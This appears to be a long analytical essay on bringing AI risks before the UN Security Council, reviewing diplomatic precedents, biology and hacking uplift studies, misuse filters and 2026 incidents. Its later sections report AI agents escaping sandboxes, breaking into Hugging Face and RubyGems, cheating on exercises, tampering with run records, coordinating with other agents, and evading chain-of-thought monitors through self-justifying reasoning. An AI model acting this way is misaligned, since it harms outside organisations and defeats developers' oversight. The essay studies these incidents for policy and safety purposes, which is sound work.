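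The climate vote of December 2021 shows that even a modest resolution can be vetoed. Ireland and Niger proposed that the UN build climate-related security risks into its work on preventing conflict, and that the Secretary-General report on them. The resolution would not have required anyone to cut emissions. It had 113 co-sponsors and received twelve votes in favour, but Russia vetoed it. China abstained, and India voted against it, arguing that climate change belonged in the UN climate convention, where every state has a seat. The same argument would apply to AI, with the General Assembly as the forum. The veto did not stop the Council from discussing the subject, and fourteen months later Malta used its presidency to hold a debate on rising seas.

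| Precedent | Resembles loss of control in | Differs in |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1540, 2004 | Making governments control private parties | People seeking weapons; the United States in favour |
| Resolution 2177, Ebola, 2014 | Harm that nobody intends | Affected states asked for help; thousands already dead |
| Resolution 2532, COVID-19, 2020 | A source inside a permanent member | A natural hazard; no orders about the source |
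| Climate draft, 2021 | Sources inside several permanent members; harm mostly still to come | Slow, and not the work of a few companies |

The closest precedent may be the Chernobyl accident. In April 1986, operators lost control of a reactor there during a safety test, and it exploded. Radioactive material drifted over Europe, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly for more than two days. The Soviet Union was a permanent member of the Security Council with a veto, and the Council took no action. The useful response came quickly from a specialist body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, where governments had adopted a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents by September. The Soviet Union signed it.

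Barrot compared AI to the dawn of the atomic age and said the world must regulate it as it did the atom, Borenstein and Peltz report. If the parallel holds, the Council would act only late in the process. A treaty set most of the rules for nuclear technology, and the agency's inspectors checked compliance. The Council imposed sanctions after the agency reported a state for breaking its obligations, as it did with Iran in 2006. Step 5 needs that kind of contribution, but AI has no such treaty or inspectors yet. Iran also lacked the veto that a permanent member could use to block sanctions against itself.

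### The veto held by the two leading AI powers

The most obvious objection to bringing either of Amodei's two risks before the Council is that the United States and China can each veto binding limits on their own AI companies.

The objection is weaker against the other things the Council might do. In October 2024 all fifteen members, including Russia, agreed on a statement that scientific developments deserved more systematic attention. A year later, however, Russia questioned how AI as a general theme related to the Council's mandate. The permanent members also largely share an interest in preventing biological terrorism, since a pandemic started by terrorists would harm all of them, which is why Resolution 1540 passed with no votes against it.

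A harder version of the objection is that the two powers may not need the Council. Borenstein and Peltz report that before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, the US Treasury Secretary said the two countries had discussed a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. If the two governments can warn each other directly, a fifteen-member Council adds little between them. It adds more for other countries such as Australia, whose database an American agent had entered and which would get nothing from a hotline between Washington and Beijing.

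### The case for the General Assembly

Other UN bodies already do much of what the Council would need to do first. In August 2025, the General Assembly set the terms for the scientific panel that Bengio co-chairs and for an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance (resolution 79/325). The Assembly has also spent two decades on cybersecurity, and some of that work is directly relevant to runaway agents. States have agreed that they should not knowingly let their territory be used for wrongful acts online, and 121 of them had named a contact for serious cyber incidents by January 2026.

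| Body | Who sits on it | What it can do about AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | 15 states | Discuss, investigate, bind all states | Five vetoes; no AI experts of its own |
| General Assembly | All 193 states | Debate, recommend, create new bodies | Cannot bind states |
| Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | Assess the evidence and report each year | No power over states or companies |
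| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments, with companies and civil society | Discuss the panel's findings | Meets once a year; cannot bind |
| Global Mechanism on cybersecurity | All 193 states | Develop norms and contacts for cyber incidents | Voluntary norms, written for the conduct of states |

The best argument for the Assembly is that every UN member state has a seat. UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance* cites a 2024 count in which 118 countries belonged to no major AI governance initiative, while seven, all developed, belonged to all of them. The panel is also better placed to say what happened in an incident. It published a brief on OpenAI's escaped agents as the Assembly's session opened in September 2026.

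The Assembly's process is slow, though. In November the Secretary-General urged nations to establish AI safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The Dialogue meets annually, so it would hold about one session in that time.

These bodies mostly don't compete. The panel could establish facts for the Council to use. A standing briefing from the panel would require few resources and would give the Council some of the technical advice it lacks. The only conflict comes from Article 12, which bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute or situation while the Council is dealing with it, unless the Council asks. UN practice has loosened that rule, and a general debate about AI safety shouldn't trigger it, but a formal Council case about one incident might.

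### Who decides once AI is a security matter

Some governments worry more about what would happen if the Council succeeded than about whether it would fail. Before the September 2025 debate, Security Council Report found that several Council members were wary of treating AI narrowly as a security question and preferred the General Assembly and specialist forums. In *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, published in early 2026, Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center describes a fear among developing countries that rich states will write the rules and keep the technology. Health and education ministries have views on AI that defence ministries don't, but they rarely get to speak in the Council.

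Pytlak focuses mainly on a statement that only four of the Council's fifteen members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) issued on 31 December 2025. The four committed to keep following what AI means for the Council's mandate but took no position on how to govern AI. Pytlak reads this caution as a sign of how divided states are over whether the Council should have any role in AI governance, but also sees it as a useful opening, because it lets members watch the risks without first settling who is in charge.

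The worry has some basis in the history of Resolution 1540. Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540* reports that the five permanent members negotiated over the American draft for months before they opened the debate to the ten elected members or the public. But the worry seems overdone for a briefing like Amodei's. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, now decide how fast frontier models advance and how carefully anyone tests them, so a public debate among fifteen governments involves more people. The worry would be more reasonable if the same five governments drafted a binding rule on AI in private, because that rule would apply to 178 states that had no vote on it.

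## Experiments and tests on misuse

Step 1 of Amodei's argument includes the empirical claim that people could use AI to do grave harm. His example was a bioterrorist building a biological weapon. There is no public record of anyone doing this with AI's help, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from experiments with volunteers, tests of the models, and misuse that AI companies have caught.

Uplift is what matters in all of these experiments and tests. It is how much more able a person is to do a harmful task with an AI model than with other tools. A model that correctly explains a textbook chapter gives little uplift to someone who could have read the textbook.

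### Trials with volunteers

Uplift trials are designed like drug trials. Researchers recruit volunteers and randomly divide them into two groups, one with the ordinary internet and the other with the internet plus an AI model. Both groups attempt the same task in the same time, and ideally the people scoring the results don't know who used AI. Random assignment should make the groups about equally able and motivated, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a harmless task that needs similar skills, or ask only for a written plan.

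The largest laboratory trial published by early 2026 found almost no difference between novices with AI and novices without it in completing the core tasks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Seventy-seven could use the best models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then offered, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 had the internet without AI. Nobody taught them any biology, and they worked through tasks that together resemble making a virus, using a harmless virus. Four of the 77 with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

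This is weaker evidence against uplift than it looks. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few people did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The volunteers with AI did tend to get further before they failed. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, the AI group had more successes than the internet group. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical one by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

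Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models often recommended the wrong materials, and beginners couldn't tell. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became somewhat less confident in it, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

On a computer, models of the same generation helped much more. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices hard biology problems to solve on screen, some with AI and some without. The headline result was that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which isn't quite the same thing. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%:

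- The odds of a right answer went from about 5 to 95 to about 17 to 83, which is roughly four times higher.
- Accuracy itself was about three and a half times higher.
- The absolute gain was about 12 percentage points, so novices with AI still got roughly five answers in six wrong.

Whether the relative or the absolute figure matters more depends on the threat. If a thousand people each try something that takes one right answer, AI raises the number who succeed from about 50 to 170, and the relative increase is alarming. If one person has to get twenty things right in a row, they have almost no chance at either 5% or 17% on each. Relative figures can also make AI look like a hindrance when the difference is tiny. In the laboratory trial, volunteers with AI were 21% less likely to finish, a difference of one person.

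Zhang and colleagues also had a weaker design, because they randomly assigned only the 47 volunteers with a technical background, and the other ten alternated between using AI and working without it. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

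In one of its own trials in 2025, Anthropic gave people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Each group had only 8 to 10 people. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed this trial but none by six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although OpenAI had tested GPT-4 with 100 people in early 2024. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic found notable uplift in its trials, which helped persuade the company to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

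By April 2026 Anthropic was running tests with biologists who had doctorates. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports Anthropic's tests of the model, describes asking them to write a complete plan for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked for 18 errors, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. Biologists using Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Opus 4.6. Biologists with only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos group. Even the best plan had two of these errors, so none of the plans would have worked.

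Comparisons between the models are uncertain. In an earlier round, biologists using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 fatal errors, fewer than those who used its successor, but they had four days instead of three. With about ten people in each group, a difference of one error may also be due to chance. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 working alone, so the biologists who used it seem to have added little.

| Trial | People | Models | Task | Result |
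|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 to 10 per group | Claude, 2025 | Plan to acquire a weapon | Notable uplift |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Mid-2025, three companies | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Mostly mid-2025 | Biology problems on a computer | About 17% right with AI, 5% without |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 28 biologists | Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | Written plan for a virology procedure | Fewer fatal errors with Mythos Preview, no workable plan |
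| Anthropic, April 2026 | 10 biologists, all with AI | Mythos Preview | Plan for a biological catastrophe | No plan both much improved by AI and likely to succeed |

### What the models can do in biology

Capability evaluations test the model without volunteers, which makes them quick enough to run before every release. But you can't tell from a high score what an attacker would achieve.

In 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about problems that come up in laboratory work. That summer, o3 was one of the models available to the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial, but they finished no more often than the people without AI. Experts wrote the test questions in their own vocabulary, while a beginner with a failing experiment may not know what to ask, or may not notice that the answer is wrong.

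Anthropic sorts its biology results into two levels. A model reaches the lower level if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, and the higher level if it could help expert teams make new weapons that might do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published the day before Amodei's briefing, puts that model at the lower level but not the higher.

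The lower level is close to the bioterrorist Amodei described, so Anthropic officially treats its current models as able to give the kind of help he warned about. In August it went further and said that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". None of the trials above supports a claim that strong, but they don't refute it either, because the only large laboratory trial used models more than a year older.

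In April, Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading of its rule for the higher level, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave "significant help" to expert teams, simply by making them more productive. It said it would probably revise the wording, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold. The literal reading does seem too broad, since a good search engine would also meet it. Still, outsiders have to place a lot of trust in Anthropic when it writes the rule, runs the test and then rewrites the rule.

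### What the models can do in hacking

Amodei also mentioned cybersecurity to the Council. Tests in this area come much closer to real attacks, because hacking doesn't require manual skill or a laboratory.

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated computer network built for practising attacks). According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had not planted a way in, so the models had to find their own. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours 18 minutes, at an estimated cost of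 $50.

Eight months earlier, the AI Security Institute's easier range, a small and poorly defended network, was still difficult for models. The institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish it, did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real company might have noticed the intruder during those five hours and shut it out. A criminal using the public version of the model would also have to get past the safeguards. But criminals can choose poorly defended targets, and many hospitals and town councils have nobody watching their networks at night. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told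 organisations to reassess their resilience now.

A second set of tests suggests the same trend, though less dramatically. Irregular, a security company, tested whether the models could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on the hard challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra, and on the easy ones from 14% to 63%. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges, labeled "Elite". This suggests that the perfect score on Zero Energy was partly due to the range having become too easy.

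The evidence for dangerous capability is therefore stronger in hacking than in biology. Amodei led with biology, where the danger is harder to prove, presumably because the worst case is much worse.

### Misuse that companies have caught

Threat reports, in which AI companies describe misuse they have found and stopped, are the only evidence here about people who actually intended misuse. Anthropic published one about two weeks before the briefing. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, reports that the threat report covered December 2025 to August 2026 and that the users it described included spyware vendors and state-sponsored propagandists.

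*Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes five biology cases from the same report. In one, a user linked to a military research institute asked for help with a grant application for work that would make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. Claude refused, and the user tried to bypass the block by accessing less restricted models.

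Leong describes the people in these cases as scientists and state-backed research groups. Some of them may have regarded their work as legitimate, and applying for a grant would be unusual for terrorists. "Attempts to build biological weapons" overstates what Anthropic reported about the grant application. The cases show that people with training, and probably with laboratories, want this kind of help from AI, but they are weak evidence of a threat from untrained bioterrorists.

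Readers can't tell from threat reports how common misuse is. Anthropic said that its cases were the most notable and novel ones and "aren't typical misuse", and a company can report only what it detects on its own service.

It is also unclear from the reports how much the AI added. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since early 2024, and concluded that attackers were mostly adding AI to old methods to work faster. A month later Anthropic reported a more advanced case, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about thirty organisations and the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. Only a few of those attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented passwords that didn't work. By September 2026, according to Ortutay, Anthropic was saying that lone individuals could create threats that would have been impossible a year earlier.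 The test results over the same period make that change plausible.

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance shows how hard it is to judge AI's part in a real crime. In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion, and The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) that the FBI held a North Korean group responsible. According to Futurism's November report on Binance's investigation, the hackers prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the use of Binance's tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

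Segal's account fits the group's history. In February 2025, when AI models were far weaker, the FBI blamed the same group for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit. If he is right, the Binance theft provides little evidence about uplift. The danger came from a company giving an AI tool so much access that whoever controlled it could do great damage. A filter that stops criminals from asking a chatbot for help would not have prevented that.

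### How the misuse filters work

Anthropic's main defence against dangerous requests is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor users' requests and the model's responses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a classifier is triggered, the system passes the request to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology and answers the user instead.

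A stricter classifier lets fewer harmful questions through but blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology blocked, including questions from people who only wanted to understand their blood test. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, and biology requests then went to a weaker model about 85% less often. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked.

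The 85% figure measures the benefit to ordinary users, not safety. Anthropic gave no rate for harmful requests that get through, and said only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. It kept releasing new models to the public with such filters until November, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that general releases of new frontier models would pause until the filters improve. Some users can also legitimately avoid the filters. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and organisations doing approved work in biology or security can apply for Mythos. Safety therefore depends partly on how well Anthropic vets these organisations.

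Earlier safeguards did little to slow people down. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of their volunteers with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them. Some may have struggled without mentioning it, and the models were older and mostly had weaker filters than Fable 5. But the volunteers could choose among several companies' models, as a real attacker could, and one company's filter can't stop a user from switching to another company's model.

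Open models are a bigger weakness because their users can remove the safeguards. In tests during 2025, these models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in hacking, and the AI Security Institute found a smaller gap in early 2026. The institute warned against using this finding to predict how fast open models would match the frontier's more recent jumps in ability. If they catch up at roughly the earlier pace, filters on Claude and GPT give defenders several months to prepare.

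### Whether information is the bottleneck

Sceptics about AI bioterrorism argue that terrorists were never held back by a lack of information. They say a weapon requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and a chatbot supplies none of these. The history of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, supports their case. The cult had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. Hong and colleagues' trial also supports the sceptics. Anthropic partly agrees with them, warning in the Mythos Preview system card that even a perfect written plan would leave a significant gap between plan and execution.

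The trial also provides some evidence for the other side. Over half of the volunteers without AI learned to keep human cells alive over several rounds of growth, a skill that people usually learn from a teacher in the lab. If beginners can learn that from videos, hands-on skill is a lower barrier than the sceptics assume, at least for some steps. The trial can't settle the argument about materials, because the researchers provided them. Suppliers' checks on orders are one barrier to getting materials, and Anthropic tests whether its models could help someone evade those checks. Mythos Preview did worse on that test than two earlier models.

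The better reply to the sceptics is that some people already have the skills and materials, and a lack of advice may well be what stops them, or at least slows them down. Over a dozen experts tried Mythos Preview on weapons scenarios for Anthropic, and the median expert said it saved meaningful time. None rated it equal to a world-leading expert. So the sceptics are probably right about untrained people using the models of 2025, but their case is much weaker for a trained team using a model from late 2026. Such a team might work for a state, though, which isn't the threat Amodei described to the Council.

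### What each kind of study can show

| Design | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial | Whether a model helps people do physical work | How later models would do, or whether an attacker could get the materials |
| Planning or computer trial | Whether people with a model write better plans or answers | Whether anyone could carry out the plan |
| Capability evaluation | What a new model can do before its release | How much of that ability an attacker could use |
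| Cyber range | Whether a model can complete a whole attack by itself | How it would do with safeguards on, against people defending the network |
| Threat report | That real people attempt misuse, and some of their methods | How common it is, or what they could have done without AI |

The most useful study that hasn't been done would have biologists of varied experience use a late-2026 model in a laboratory for several months, and compare them with similar people who had only the internet. It would take so long that the model would be out of date before the results appeared. Anthropic said in April that it was supporting longer studies of hands-on skill.

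## Incidents and tests on loss of control

The other half of step 1 in Amodei's argument is that developers could lose control of AI that then does grave harm. The evidence here is more direct than the evidence on bioterrorism, because in 2026 AI agents really did break into companies' systems. But people use "loss of control" for very different things:

- a breakout, in which an agent goes past its limits while working on one task
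- unreliable correction, in which a developer can't count on noticing, stopping and fixing such behaviour
- permanent loss, in which people cannot regain control at all

Amodei's warnings cover more than breakouts. The one Stanciuc reports is about developers' ability to control their models. A developer who can shut down a misbehaving agent and fix the model still has that ability, so the warning is about whether developers can correct their models. His phrase "risk to humanity as a whole" implies something worse, a permanent or nearly permanent loss of control. He had been more specific in his essay of 12 September, warning that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*.

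The incidents known when Amodei spoke were all breakouts. They support his argument only to the extent that they are also evidence about whether people can correct an AI system or whether a loss of control would be permanent.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and RubyGems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should have had no internet access. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine, and obtained credentials and some internal data. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

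Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over five days. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the company later corrected the duration to about four and a half days, two and a half of them inside its own systems. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's technical account of the incident, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Every destructive command the agent sent to the cloud service was a dry run, which simulates the action without carrying it out.

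The agents were trying to cheat on a set of 898 exercises. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its models had never solved 198 of them, and that 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. Most agents had already found the right answer by a shortcut, but they had read that the scoring might check how they got it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face in search of a more convincing solution. OpenAI's version of the scoring made no such check, and the attack gained them nothing.

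Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour without payment from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to help each other cheat and that 700 of them joined the attack. The agents tried to mislead the automatic scorer and alter the records of their own runs, but rarely seemed to intend to deceive people. Bengio told the Council that agents had changed their answers to hide their cheating, which fits this account if they were hiding it from the scorer. Almost all the data the investigators saw came from 7 to 13 July, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well its safeguards or repairs worked.

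Some agents read the message board, called the activity unethical in their reasoning, and left without taking part. One agent hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task, then carried on when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. So an agent that behaves well when tested alone may behave worse among other agents.

An earlier incident, in May, is in some ways more troubling because it apparently had nothing to do with a hacking exercise. It involved RubyGems, which distributes software packages for the programming language Ruby. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* that agents uploaded more than 2,000 packages to it on 11 and 12 May, and that RubyGems closed new sign-ups for four days. The agents were using the packages to collect already public information from British council websites. They also tried to steal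 users' access keys, and nobody has established whether they succeeded.

Three outside researchers traced the packages to OpenAI, on evidence they acknowledge is circumstantial. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) adds that in June the agents fetched 49 of the same files as another group of OpenAI agents, which had used a German wiki to swap answers. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents were involved and said their tasks were benign. If so, OpenAI did not intend an attack, but its agents tried to steal keys while working on a harmless research task.

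### The four Claude cases

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and on 30 July it reported three incidents. In August it found a fourth, which its first review had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) found no others as serious.

Anthropic analysed the cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), two weeks before the briefing. In each one, Claude's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text, in an exercise built by an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error left a real connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were in bounds. As usual in such tests, the safeguards against hacking were off.

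| Model | How it read its surroundings | What it did | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Kept stating that they were simulated | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | No |
| Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise | Downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | No |
| Internal research model | Took the internet for a complete replica | Broke into outside systems | Yes, once it realised they were real |
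| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Anthropic has not yet analysed this in depth | Broke into outside systems | It tried to abort the task and could not |

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that the internet was simulated. In September, it withdrew that judgement, conceding that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. It found two kinds of misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developer wants: biased reasoning, which meant interpreting the evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue, and recklessness, which meant being willing to do harm to finish the task.

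The case for biased reasoning rests on experiments in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If the model had simply been confused, clearer evidence should have changed its behaviour more. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer outputs without the preceding context were also much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

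The research model behaved well partly by chance. When Anthropic reran it from similar points, it continued the attack most of the time. Opus 4.7 responded better to correction, and it attacked far less often when Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic found no attempt in any of the four cases to conceal evidence, work with other agents or pursue a goal beyond the exercise. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it published the transcript of the worst case, involving Mythos 5, so others can check it. METR has also begun an investigation with access to transcripts and staff. In later questioning, however, Mythos 5 was not entirely candid. It admitted possible harm more readily when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answers, though this falls well short of hiding an attack.

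CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) report that Meta and Google confirmed similar cases. Four competing companies have had such incidents, so it's hard to blame one careless team or one badly trained model.

### Whether developers can correct their models

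Breakouts therefore happen, and no serious party disputes it. Unreliable correction is harder to judge, and the most useful evidence is the sequence of events at OpenAI:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that they did not need to stop the test.
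- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded a shared server, OpenAI took the server offline and cancelled their credentials. It resumed the tests two days later.
- On 8 July the agents were back on the internet with a new message board.
- On 13 July Hugging Face cut off their access to its systems.
- On 19 July OpenAI noticed suspicious activity. The same day, agents gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters.

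Hugging Face ended the break-in six days before OpenAI noticed that something was wrong. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted monitoring with spotting the intrusion, which the company had announced publicly before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. RubyGems waited longer to learn who was responsible. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) notes that, according to the researchers, OpenAI had not told RubyGems of its role before their report in September. He argues that OpenAI either could not find the attack in its own records or knew about it and did not disclose it. The first possibility would be the more serious problem for control.

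Nothing in this sequence shows agents resisting a shutdown. Staff saw the signs but did not understand them at first, and once OpenAI did, it stopped the tests and locked away the model. Amodei spoke of developers' *ability* to control their models, and in most of this sequence OpenAI had that ability but failed to use it. The exception is the week of 5 July, when OpenAI found a problem and applied what it thought was a fix, and the agents got around it within three days. In September an OpenAI research model again gained limited internet access, and the company paused its most advanced training for eleven days.

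OpenAI's main remedy is to monitor the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI had already studied this attack to improve its monitors, so the estimate probably overstates how well they work.

Anthropic's results show how such monitoring can fail. One of its monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as fake. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions, it flagged about half. A developer that relies on reading a model's reasoning can therefore miss bad behaviour that the model has mistakenly justified to itself, even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. Anthropic's newer monitors, which watch for attempts to leave the sandbox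 and block them immediately, caught the behaviour reliably.

Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5 and trained only one of them on exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Staff found the other version more usable, so Anthropic released that one, a choice it now calls a mistake. It later trained a half-trained copy of the model on more of these exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the copy averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic could therefore reduce the problem, but it never found out why Mythos 5 was so much worse than its other models.

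### Tests of newer models

Anthropic also rebuilt parts of the incidents as simulations. In the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Another AI was steering each run towards bad behaviour, so the comparison between models is more useful than the percentages themselves. The ranking also varies with the test. Anthropic's chart puts the rate of attempts to leave the sandbox at 59% for Mythos 5, 70% for the older Sonnet 4.6 and zero for Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try.

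The sandbox tests used ordinary programming tasks, not hacking exercises. Newer models generally tried to leave the sandbox less often than older ones. In the Opus line, the share of runs with an attempt fell from 56% for Opus 4.6 to 48% for Opus 4.7, 35% for Opus 4.8 and 15% for Opus 5.

That would be a large improvement if the models behaved the same way in real life. But Anthropic warns that more capable models may recognise when someone is evaluating them and behave better only then. The results don't prove that the newer models did this, but the tests can't rule it out.

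Suspicion that a situation is fake can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 attacked real companies while stating that nothing was real, and in Anthropic's simulations the newer models did serious harm only when they also stated that their surroundings were fake. A model may behave worse than it would in real life if it thinks nobody can get hurt, and better if it thinks its conduct is being graded. A low rate of bad behaviour could therefore result from good character or from the model suspecting a test, and a high rate could partly result from an unconvincing simulation.

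Anthropic also built a simplified copy of the July attack, around an exercise that no agent could solve honestly. None of the eight production models it tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat attacked it in 38% of runs. This suggests that learning to cheat in training makes such attacks more likely. OpenAI's records are consistent with this, showing that complex cheating increased during a training run that contributed to the model behind the real attack.

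But a low average is less reassuring when thousands of agents run at once. If a model cheated in one run in a hundred, about twelve agents in a group of 1,200 would cheat. Very few cheats lead to a break-in, but in July a single agent started the new message board, and more than 50 others were posting on it within hours. Anthropic's rates count individual runs, so they don't measure how quickly one agent's bad idea would spread. The company says it is adapting its tests to include groups of agents.

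### Setup errors or warnings

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos treats the summer's incidents as failures of ordinary computer security. McKerchar calls the Hugging Face breach "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and finds the same lessons in the Claude cases. TechSpot quotes Anthropic describing a "failure of operational security". On this view, the tests need to be properly isolated, and Anthropic agrees that its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned.

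The setup error explains how Claude reached the internet, but not why Opus 4.7 attacked a target it recognised as a real company. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). At OpenAI, the agents got past controls that the company had tested and trusted. Better isolation would still have prevented most of the damage, so McKerchar is right that it should be fixed first.

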